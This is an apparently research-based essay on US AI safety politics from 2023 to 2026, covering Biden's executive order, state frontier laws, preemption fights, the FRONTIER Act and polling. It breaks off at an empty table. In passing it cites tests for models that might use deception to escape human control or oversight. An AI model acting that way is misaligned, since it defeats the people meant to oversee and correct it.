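On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which made several of the safety advocates' ideas federal policy. It used the Defense Production Act to require any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government. The company also had to report how it was protecting the model from theft and how the model had performed in tests for dangerous abilities. The order counted a model as dangerous if, for example, it could help non-experts make biological weapons or could use deception to escape "human control or oversight". The order did not give the government power to stop a company from releasing a model.

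These rules were a small part of a very long document. Biden set out eight principles. In one, he promised workers a say over AI, "including through collective bargaining". In another, he required AI policy to advance equity and civil rights, and cited an earlier order on racial equity. Time's summary of the threats the order tackled listed civil rights first, then privacy and national security.

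This bundling made sense for a Democratic president. Unions and civil rights groups belonged to his coalition, and the researchers who had objected to talk of extinction got much of what they wanted. But the safety advocates had not negotiated an alliance with these groups. The administration combined their demands, and some supporters of the safety rules would not have chosen these partners. In Marshall and colleagues' climate experiment, social justice measures reduced conservatives' support for a package, but nobody ran a similar test on Biden's order.

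Trump came out against the order within about two months, promising at a rally in Iowa that December to cancel it and to "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens", according to The Washington Times (2024). In July 2024 the Republican Party (2024) put the promise to cancel the order in its platform, arguing that the order "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". Fortune (2024) wrote that the 2024 presidential election could be the first in which the candidates offered competing visions for AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the platform's language an unsurprising backlash to Biden's attempt to "make AI laws by executive decree" (R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*).

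None of these attacks mentioned testing for biological weapons or reporting large training runs. If Biden had issued those rules on their own, Republicans would have had less reason to call them left-wing. They could still have said the rules slowed innovation, and Thierer's complaint about governing by decree would have applied just as well.

### Repeal and renaming

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* lists the revocation as item "ggg" in a section of a larger order, which makes it the 59th of 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda that Trump cancelled together. The director of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, told Fortune (2025) that agencies had frozen work on Biden's AI policies within days.

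Trump signed a replacement for Biden's order on 23 January. It called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and told officials to review everything agencies had done under the earlier order (Federal Register, 2025). They were to suspend or rewrite whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI but could keep the rest. Fortune connected the language about bias to Elon Musk, then a Trump adviser, who had warned against "woke AI" that reflected liberal views.

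Critics who called AI woke objected to what chatbots said about race, sex and politics. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which required agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. The order had little to do with catastrophic risk. But Biden had addressed bias and frontier safety in the same document, and people who disliked the bias provisions had no particular reason to distinguish them from the safety provisions.

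The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up in the Commerce Department to test advanced models, survived under another name. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security. But under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center would keep voluntary agreements with developers and tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. FedScoop, which covers government technology, judged that the center's main role appeared "more or less the same". The department did not list loss of human control among its examples of risks.

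### Anthropic and the Pentagon

By late 2025 the criticism centered on Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. The company talks about AI risk more than its competitors do, and it had links to most of the early allies. Moskovitz was an early investor, an Open Philanthropy official had sat on its board, and it had hired several former Biden officials. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain rules that would hurt start-ups. He also said it wanted to bring in "woke AI" through Democratic states.

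Left-wing critics had made the first accusation in 2023, against both OpenAI and Anthropic. It deserves to be taken seriously because large companies can often bear the cost of regulation better than small ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the California law his company had just supported exempted smaller developers from its main requirements. The charge about wokeness is weaker because that law dealt with catastrophic risk, not chatbots' political opinions.

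In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of military work. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. Two courts reached different conclusions, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October,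 according to The Next Web, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The California ruling supports the view that Anthropic's reputation as a political opponent hurt it. The appeals court's reasoning is harder to interpret. Every developer can influence its models, so this alone doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic, but the government could answer that Anthropic was the one trying to limit what the military did. A company with no connection to Biden or effective altruism might have been treated the same way if it had insisted on the same terms.

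### California's SB 1047

California offers a partial test of how much the Democratic label mattered, because Democrats controlled its government and Trump had no say. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold in Biden's order, and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause mass casualties or comparable damage, be able to shut them down, and hire outside auditors. Wiener left out civil rights and labour provisions like those in Biden's order, though the bill would have protected whistleblowers and created a public computing cluster.

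*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) observes that the bill's supporters and opponents did not divide along the usual lines. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists three sponsors: the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which wanted to curb the power of large technology companies. Hinton and Bengio backed the bill, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Musk, who had endorsed Trump the month before. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that more than 125 people from the entertainment industry signed a letter supporting it. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, along with prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and San Francisco's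 mayor, London Breed.

The legislature divided more neatly by party. Wiener's office called the final Senate vote bipartisan, but the roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) gives that word little support. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August:

| | For | Against | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 9 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 |

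Opposition had also grown in the state Senate. In May, one senator voted against the bill and seven did not vote; in August, nine voted against it. Wiener had weakened the bill in between, so senators were not reacting to tougher rules. The Republican platform came out during those months, but most of the industry's campaign against the bill also took place then, and the votes don't show which had more effect.

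Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky. He also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Taken literally, his main objection supports covering more models. The California Chamber of Commerce, which thanked him for the veto, objected instead that the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber (2024)).

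Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 may have been excuses, since he had plenty of cause to keep the companies happy. Whatever his motive, the bill failed even though Republicans lacked the power to stop it. Its unusual range of supporters was not enough to save it, because its opponents included Democrats whom Newsom had to work with and companies his state depended on.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, but it omits the earlier bill's requirement for outside audits. In September 2026 he signed two bills creating a framework for independent audits of AI systems. The companies had delayed and softened regulation in California, but the state did not become hostile to it.

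### Would Republicans have opposed it anyway?

The timing gives some support to the view that an alliance with Democrats turned Republicans against AI safety policy. Republican local officials were moving towards regulation in mid-2023. Biden signed his AI order that October, Trump promised to cancel it in December, and the Republican platform later attacked it, naming Biden. Coppock's research on party cues suggests we should expect this, because a party's endorsement tends to lower support among the other party's followers. But Hatz and colleagues did not survey local officials again after the order, so we don't know whether the Republicans among them changed their minds.

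An executive order is also a poor way to win over Republicans, because it needs no sponsors from their party. Safety advocates could have insisted on working through Congress, where Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing plan already had a sponsor from each party. The counter-argument is that Congress was unlikely to act. Its members introduced 181 bills on AI in 2023, up from 88 the year before, but could not agree on a comprehensive law. People who thought dangerous models might arrive within a few years had reason to prefer an order, even one that could be revoked in 2025, because a bill might never pass.

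The rival view is that Republicans would have opposed the rules whoever proposed them. Trump cancelled 77 other Biden-era orders and memoranda on the same day, on subjects unrelated to AI. Republican officials were already less keen on regulation in 2022, before Biden had done much about AI. Business interests defeated a safety bill in a Democratic state, and they would surely have found Republican legislators easier to persuade. But business interests explain the first attack less convincingly, since Trump's complaint in Iowa was about censorship, not costs to companies.

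Trump probably repealed the order mainly out of general opposition to Biden, since he would likely have cancelled almost any AI order Biden had signed. The alliance hurt the safety rules mainly by leaving them in an executive order, which a new president could revoke in a day, alongside provisions that made them easy to call left-wing. Opposition to the content of the rules seems to have been weaker. Companies no longer had to report their large training runs, but the government kept testing models by agreement with developers. Trump's own AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for more research on understanding and controlling AI systems. Earlier that month, all but one Senate Republican had voted to leave state AI laws in place.

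## The cross-party coalition against federal preemption of state AI laws

In July 2025 AI safety groups, parents, unions and artists helped persuade the Senate to vote 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws. The following summer many of the same groups opposed a draft bill that would have put AI safety rules into federal law, because it would also have overridden state laws. The coalition is unusually broad, but so far it has been much better at stopping federal bills than at passing them.

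### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to their budget bill that would have barred states and cities from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Supporters of preemption, such as the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity (2026), argue that large firms can bear the cost of complying with dozens of inconsistent state laws but start-ups cannot. But the clause offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a Senate Commerce Committee fact sheet attacking the idea, says the wording was broad enough to block lawsuits by people whom an AI system had injured, defrauded or discriminated against.

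The clause threatened so many laws that groups with little else in common opposed it. Parents' and child safety groups wanted states to regulate chatbots and social media, since Congress had not. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* describes a petition that these groups backed with AI safety advocates. Performers wanted to keep laws such as Tennessee's, which forbids using AI to copy a singer's voice without permission. The Senate Commerce Committee listed these "digital replica" laws among those at risk. Unions wanted states to limit how employers use AI to hire, monitor and dismiss workers, and the committee listed the AFL-CIO among the clause's opponents. Civil rights and consumer groups called the clause "sweeping" in a letter to Congress, NCLC's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025).

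State officials of both parties were defending their own power to make law. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* describes a letter from legislators in all 50 states, led by a Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota. Populist Republicans such as Senator Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, distrusted the technology companies that would benefit from preemption. AI safety groups wanted California and New York to be free to pass the frontier safety bills they were considering. Two of these groups, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), helped organise the legislators' letter alongside Mothers Against Media Addiction.

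In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the clause so that states would give up new federal broadband money if they enforced AI laws. At the end of June, he and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and artists' likenesses, provided those laws did not burden AI too heavily. Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day later, saying it could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, then proposed removing the clause. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against removing it.

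That margin exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption. The amendment needed a simple majority, so the 47 senators in the Democratic caucus needed only four Republicans to pass it. Once Blackburn and a few others had turned against the clause, its remaining supporters gained nothing by voting to keep it. Cruz voted to remove it but kept working for preemption.

The evidence that allies mattered is stronger here than in most of the earlier cases. Cruz wrote his exemptions to satisfy child safety groups and artists, and Blackburn named both, but not catastrophic risk, when she rejected the exemptions. AI safety groups therefore shared in a victory that they would have struggled to win alone and that their partners might have won without them. The coalition also had an easier task than the alliance against human cloning, which had to get a new law through the Senate.

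### Trump's call for one federal standard

Supporters of preemption kept pushing for it. Alliance for the Future's *After Reconciliation* complained that the country had chosen "fragmentation over coherence". In November 2025 Trump declared that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation, WLF 2026). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill. More than 290 state lawmakers from both parties objected (MacKenzie, *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*), and congressional leaders left preemption out.

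Some supporters of preemption made an openly partisan argument in this period. Building America's Future, a pro-Trump group, and its allies warned that a state-by-state approach would let Democrats shape AI policy. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the group was spending at least $100,000 on advertisements for a single standard. Republicans remained split despite this clear appeal to party loyalty.

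On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. He also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but spare those on child safety. Like Cruz's compromise, this exemption gave the coalition's most sympathetic members a reason to leave.

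### SB 53, the RAISE Act and their limits

AI safety groups cared most about a few state laws on the largest developers. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, covers safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Its main duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies normally have 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act has similar rules but allows only 72 hours for reporting. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, days after Trump's order. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) recounts that Illinois legislators passed a third law, SB 315, a few weeks before the federal draft of June 2026. SB 315 also requires outside audits.

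These laws are fairly weak, and *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) explains why a federal version could be stronger. A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a document that says very little, as Bullock thinks Elon Musk's xAI has done, and California cannot demand a better one. In Illinois the companies choose and pay their auditors, so the least demanding auditors are likely to get the most work. Preventing that takes detailed rules about conflicts of interest and who may be an auditor. The Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to write such rules, and the state has few people who could. The US Commerce Department, by contrast, has long experience running complicated regulations.

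### The Trahan–Obernolte draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat to join him in a preemption bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who had helped defeat the moratorium, agreed. Bullock reports that she changed course because of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability that Anthropic announced in April 2026. On 4 June the two, joined by two more members from each party, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. In an accompanying article, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they argued that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties".

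Most of the 269-page draft's safety rules would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers would have to publish and follow plans for preventing catastrophic risks, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes as risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. Companies that broke the rules could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

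The *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office adds that each of these developers would have to hire federally licensed outside assessors to check whether it was reducing the risks enough, including the risk of losing control of a model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, would run the system. The draft authorised $100 million a year for the center, up from $15 million, and let state attorneys general help enforce the rules.

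In exchange, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said this would turn the California, New York and Illinois safety laws into federal ones. It would also end California's requirement to publish summaries of training data and part of its watermarking requirement. States could still regulate how people used AI, and general laws on civil rights, labour, copyright and privacy would remain in force.

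Bullock thought the courts would strike down many more state laws than that. The draft defined development to include training a model and deciding whether it was safe to release. Judges often look at what a law does as well as what it says. When California banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs, for example, the Supreme Court held that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do. A state law about chatbots and children might fail in the same way if a company could obey it only by retraining its model. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written.

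### Why the coalition refused

Much of the coalition opposed the deal before its text was published. On 21 May, after press reports of the talks, 47 organisations signed a letter urging Trahan to "reject any deal that would preempt state AI laws" (Tech Oversight, 2026). Tech Oversight, which published the letter, campaigns against large technology companies. Only two of the signatories, Encode and the Future of Life Institute, were best known for warning about catastrophic AI risk. Most of the others worked on children's safety, sexual exploitation, labour, privacy or consumer protection, and one represented composers. The signatories feared that preemption would undo laws against deepfake pornography and rules on how apps treat children. They also argued that Trahan would be helping the funders of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if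 it does not coordinate with candidates). But they offered to work with her on federal minimum standards that left state laws in place.

ARI began an advertising campaign in Trahan's district on 1 June, three days before the draft came out. The advertisements asked voters to call Trahan and sign a petition that already had over 4,000 signatures, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*. The groups behind the petition included Encode, Public Citizen, Demand Progress and a local branch of the progressive network Indivisible. ARI later held a press conference with union leaders, civil rights advocates and child safety campaigners, and more than 200 state lawmakers opposed the draft, according to ARI's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*.

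AI safety groups had their own reasons to refuse. Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the "current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock worried most about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029. SB 53 was meant as a first step, and more capable models might soon make tougher laws politically possible. Since states had found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, the draft could have left the country with the safety rules of 2026 for years.

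### Leicht's argument about the trade

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought the safety groups had limited their own options. *The Flood*, an essay he wrote the month after the draft appeared, argues that they had made two bets. They had bet that growing public concern would bring them a better offer later, so they should defeat early deals. They had also committed themselves to the allies who beat the moratorium, who were excellent at delay but agreed on little else. Most of these allies, Leicht wrote, "would never go for a deal that traded away preemption for narrow AI safety".

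The advertisements against Trahan were Leicht's main evidence. They linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and did not discuss the draft's safety rules. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht did not think the draft would have passed even without the advertisements, and worried more about the next politician who cared about AI safety but disagreed with the coalition about copyright or privacy. That politician might keep quiet after seeing what happened to Trahan.

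Leicht expected the problem to get worse as AI companies went public and their employees became rich. Many of these employees would want to fund AI safety but would find only a few organisations able to use the money. These organisations would share the same commitments and tend to behave "like three labor unions in a trenchcoat". Leicht thought opponents could easily attack such a small cluster, and wanted donors to fund several rival organisations, each able to talk to a different part of the political spectrum.

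Leicht admits he liked the draft, but he also takes the other side seriously. Democrats are the party most likely to regulate technology, and they can hardly do so over the objections of unions, child safety groups and the public. An AI safety group that abandoned these allies might get a deal with Obernolte and then find too few Democrats to vote for it.

Bullock's account of the draft partly contradicts Leicht's. Bullock thought that if Congress overrode only the state laws on catastrophic risk and replaced them with stronger federal ones, most AI safety advocates would support the bill or stay neutral, and so would child safety advocates. On this view, the allies objected to losing their own laws in exchange for frontier safety rules, not to the rules themselves, and the sponsors could avoid that objection by drafting the bill more narrowly.

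### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors tried this in late July, when they introduced a revised version of the draft's main safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act. The bill is H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). They narrowed the preemption clause to laws on catastrophic risk, strengthened the audits and gave the government a way to halt the release of a dangerous model. Rep. Lori Trahan's office collected praise for the bill in *What They’re Saying*. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", and Leicht thought it "actually worth going for". Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that it was "meaningfully better" than the draft but that important problems remained.

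Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was less satisfied. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson pointed out that preemption would begin at once, while the new system of private assessors would take years to build. Courts might also apply the preemption clause to laws protecting patients and consumers. And the bill no longer had the three-year limit, so preemption would be permanent.

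The sponsors improved the bill within seven weeks of the protests, which suggests that the groups were right to expect a better offer. It is less clear whether the whole coalition could accept such an offer. Encode was the only signer of May's letter that Trahan's office quoted in support, and the office quoted no unions. It would surely have advertised the backing of bereaved parents or the teachers' union if it could have. Their absence fits Leicht's prediction, although they may have stayed silent without being opposed.

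### The Pro-Human Assembly

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, has tried to give the coalition something to agree on besides opposing preemption. In March 2026 it published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a set of 33 principles. They include keeping humans in charge of AI, preserving liberty and holding companies accountable, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026). The declaration also calls for avoiding concentrations of power. These aims are broad enough for a union, a church and a populist Republican to endorse, but they don't specify what a law should require.

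On 15 September the institute held an all-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The researcher Jacob Coxon had just left Anthropic over safety fears, and leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development the weekend before. The speakers included Coxon, Blackburn, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, the head of the National Association of Evangelicals and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, as Curi (2026) reported beforehand in *Scoop*. The main attraction was the pairing of Bannon with Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont.

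Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue, and both he and Bannon attacked the power of technology companies. They disagreed sharply about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026). This is a serious obstacle to a joint programme, because a treaty would need China's cooperation, and cutting China off would make that harder to get. Sanders also planned a bill with Greg Casar, the Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, to ban superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026) described the two men's proposals as "far apart".

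Other speakers had their own priorities. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, told Axios she hoped Democratic politicians would promise to make safety as important as innovation, and that this would help "turn the tide" in the election. A Republican ally might not welcome that. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after talking to a chatbot, rejected giving up a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act for "a bad AI law". "We don't trade lives," she said. This directly supports Leicht's claim that some partners will not bargain, although she was refusing a bad law and might accept a good one.

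### Trump's changing position on AI risk

Trump's administration had already become more open to regulating AI before the assembly. For months, officials had dismissed warnings about AI and concentrated on overriding state laws. After Mythos, some of them considered requiring companies to get a licence before releasing powerful models. In early June Trump signed an order for voluntary government reviews of new models. On 12 June the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to another powerful model, Fable 5, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. Bullock saw this improvised licensing as a reason for Congress to act. It also shows that fear of hackers and foreign rivals could change White House policy without the coalition's help.

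Yet in September Trump resisted the calls to slow down. He told reporters on 13 September that "negative forces" were raising the subject, and the next day he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (September 2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that companies should police safety themselves and that hasty regulation would make the US lose the race with China. Bannon blamed technology companies for Trump's reluctance to regulate, according to Reuters' *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026). That allowed Bannon to oppose the policy without breaking with the president.

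Three weeks later Trump announced a task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, Washington Examiner, October 2026). The assembly probably deserves little credit for this, since the companies' own warnings, a series of hacking incidents and an election a month away all gave Trump reasons to look active. A task force also does not by itself require companies to do anything.

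Trump's later remarks were mixed. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026). He no longer treated the danger as imaginary, but he had not accepted the laws the coalition's members wanted.

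### Can the coalition pass a law?

In Congress, the groups have so far acted as a blocking coalition, agreeing on what to stop but not on what to enact. They beat the moratorium, opposed its successor in the defence bill, and then rejected the June draft. Blocking has helped them more than it would have helped opponents of cloning, because states can regulate AI while Congress does nothing. AI safety groups have gained from Democratic control of California, New York and Illinois, which passed frontier safety laws, and from a cross-party alliance in Washington, where Republican votes in the Senate helped protect states' power to pass them.

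The downside is that the country still lacks the rules only a federal agency could run well. The coalition seems to bear little of the blame so far, because the June draft would probably have failed even if the safety groups had welcomed it. Its other opponents included some in industry and the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026). The commission said the draft did not "meet the enormity" of the moment, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

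Later proposals had better prospects. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for a House committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Trahan and Don Beyer, another Virginia Democrat, made a further appeal the day after the assembly (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*).

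In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, was negotiating a bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophes, and would let the government block unsafe ones, subject to appeal in federal court. It would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should test the models. But unlike Trahan and Obernolte, they included the majority leader and the chairman of the committee responsible. If such a bill failed because the coalition's other members refused any preemption, AI safety groups could fairly call those allies a liability.

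By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither a frontier safety law nor a general override of state AI laws. Sponsors of any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control. Democratic leaders will be under less pressure to accept preemption, but they will need Trump's signature and probably Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Republicans are likely to ask for preemption in return.

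## The 2026 midterm elections and partisan sorting on AI

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and some of them concluded that voters had also sided with the party on AI. If they are right, AI safety policy may be becoming a partisan issue, as climate change did. Polls do not show that yet. Democratic voters worry more about AI than Republican voters do, but majorities in both parties want the government to control it. Partisan sorting is clearer among politicians and the groups that fund their campaigns.

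### What each party's voters want

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In the survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% of all adults thought it was developing too slowly.

Democratic and Republican voters also agreed on much of what the government should do. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), the Associated Press report on the poll, says about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation, but they differed on limiting environmental harm and competing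 with other countries. Human control and jobs are therefore easier subjects for a cross-party alliance than the environment or China, where older party loyalties shape people's views.

A smaller online poll of 1,007 likely voters that month, *Trump and AI* (2026), found that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. Trump's influence on Republican opinion looked weak. While 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and another 42% were unsure. Many did not know his position. When asked whether he put innovation or safety first, 42% of Republicans said innovation and 28% said safety. Voters can't follow a party position they haven't noticed, so Republican opinion could still move if Trump or his successor stated one more clearly.

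Neither party had won the public's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

The 22-point partisan gap over the pace of AI is much smaller than the 62-point gap over whether humans are the main cause of global warming. The questions are too different for an exact comparison, but more than half of Republicans think AI is moving too fast, while only 28% think humans are the main cause of warming. A Republican senator who voted for AI safety rules would have more support from the party's voters than one who voted for a carbon tax.

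The growth rate of the AI gap is harder to estimate. The climate gap grew by 42 points between 2001 and 2026, or less than two points a year. If Democrats and Republicans agreed about the pace of AI when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, they have moved apart more than three times as fast on AI as on climate. But they may already have disagreed, since Hatz and colleagues found a wide gap between Democratic and Republican local officials over regulating AI even before ChatGPT, though it had narrowed a year later. Some of the present gap may also be a reaction to Trump's presidency, as the Pew Research Center's finding about trust in government regulation suggests. Figures from a single month cannot show whether the gap is old, temporary or the start of a lasting split.

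### An experiment without party labels

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested what people want from AI rules without being told which politicians support them. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States. The survey was a conjoint experiment, like those on climate packages, in which respondents compared pairs of invented proposals for governing AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed to promote innovation or ensure safety, put the government or technology companies in charge, and worked nationally or internationally.

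Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, roughly four times the effect of either of the other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. Americans also preferred government control to company control, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

Whether respondents were left-wing or right-wing did not predict whether they supported regulation in general, or which kind they chose. Respondents put more weight on safety if they thought AI was risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally. These findings should encourage anyone who hopes to keep AI out of party politics, because people in either party can come to fear a technology.

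But the result on ideology combines all seven countries, and only one in seven respondents was American, so the average could hide a split among Americans. Left and right are also not the same as Democrat and Republican. More importantly, none of the proposals had a sponsor. Most Republicans also liked the Green New Deal when a survey described it without naming a party, but many conservatives soon turned against it. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment suggests that conservatives have no ready-made objection to AI safety rules, but it cannot predict what they would think if a Democratic president proposed the same rules.

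### Four groups and their money

Two networks of super PACs did most of the spending on AI in the 2026 elections, and both supported candidates in both parties.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors.

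Public First, its main opponent, wants binding rules for companies that develop the most advanced AI. Its non-profit arm had raised $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $40 million by the election, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the non-profit Higher Ground Institute.

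Two newer groups wanted to make AI itself a campaign issue. Guardrails Alliance gets its money from AI company employees and from unions of teachers and professors. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, spent $6.5 million, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026).

| Group | What it wants | Results in the general election |
|---|---|---|
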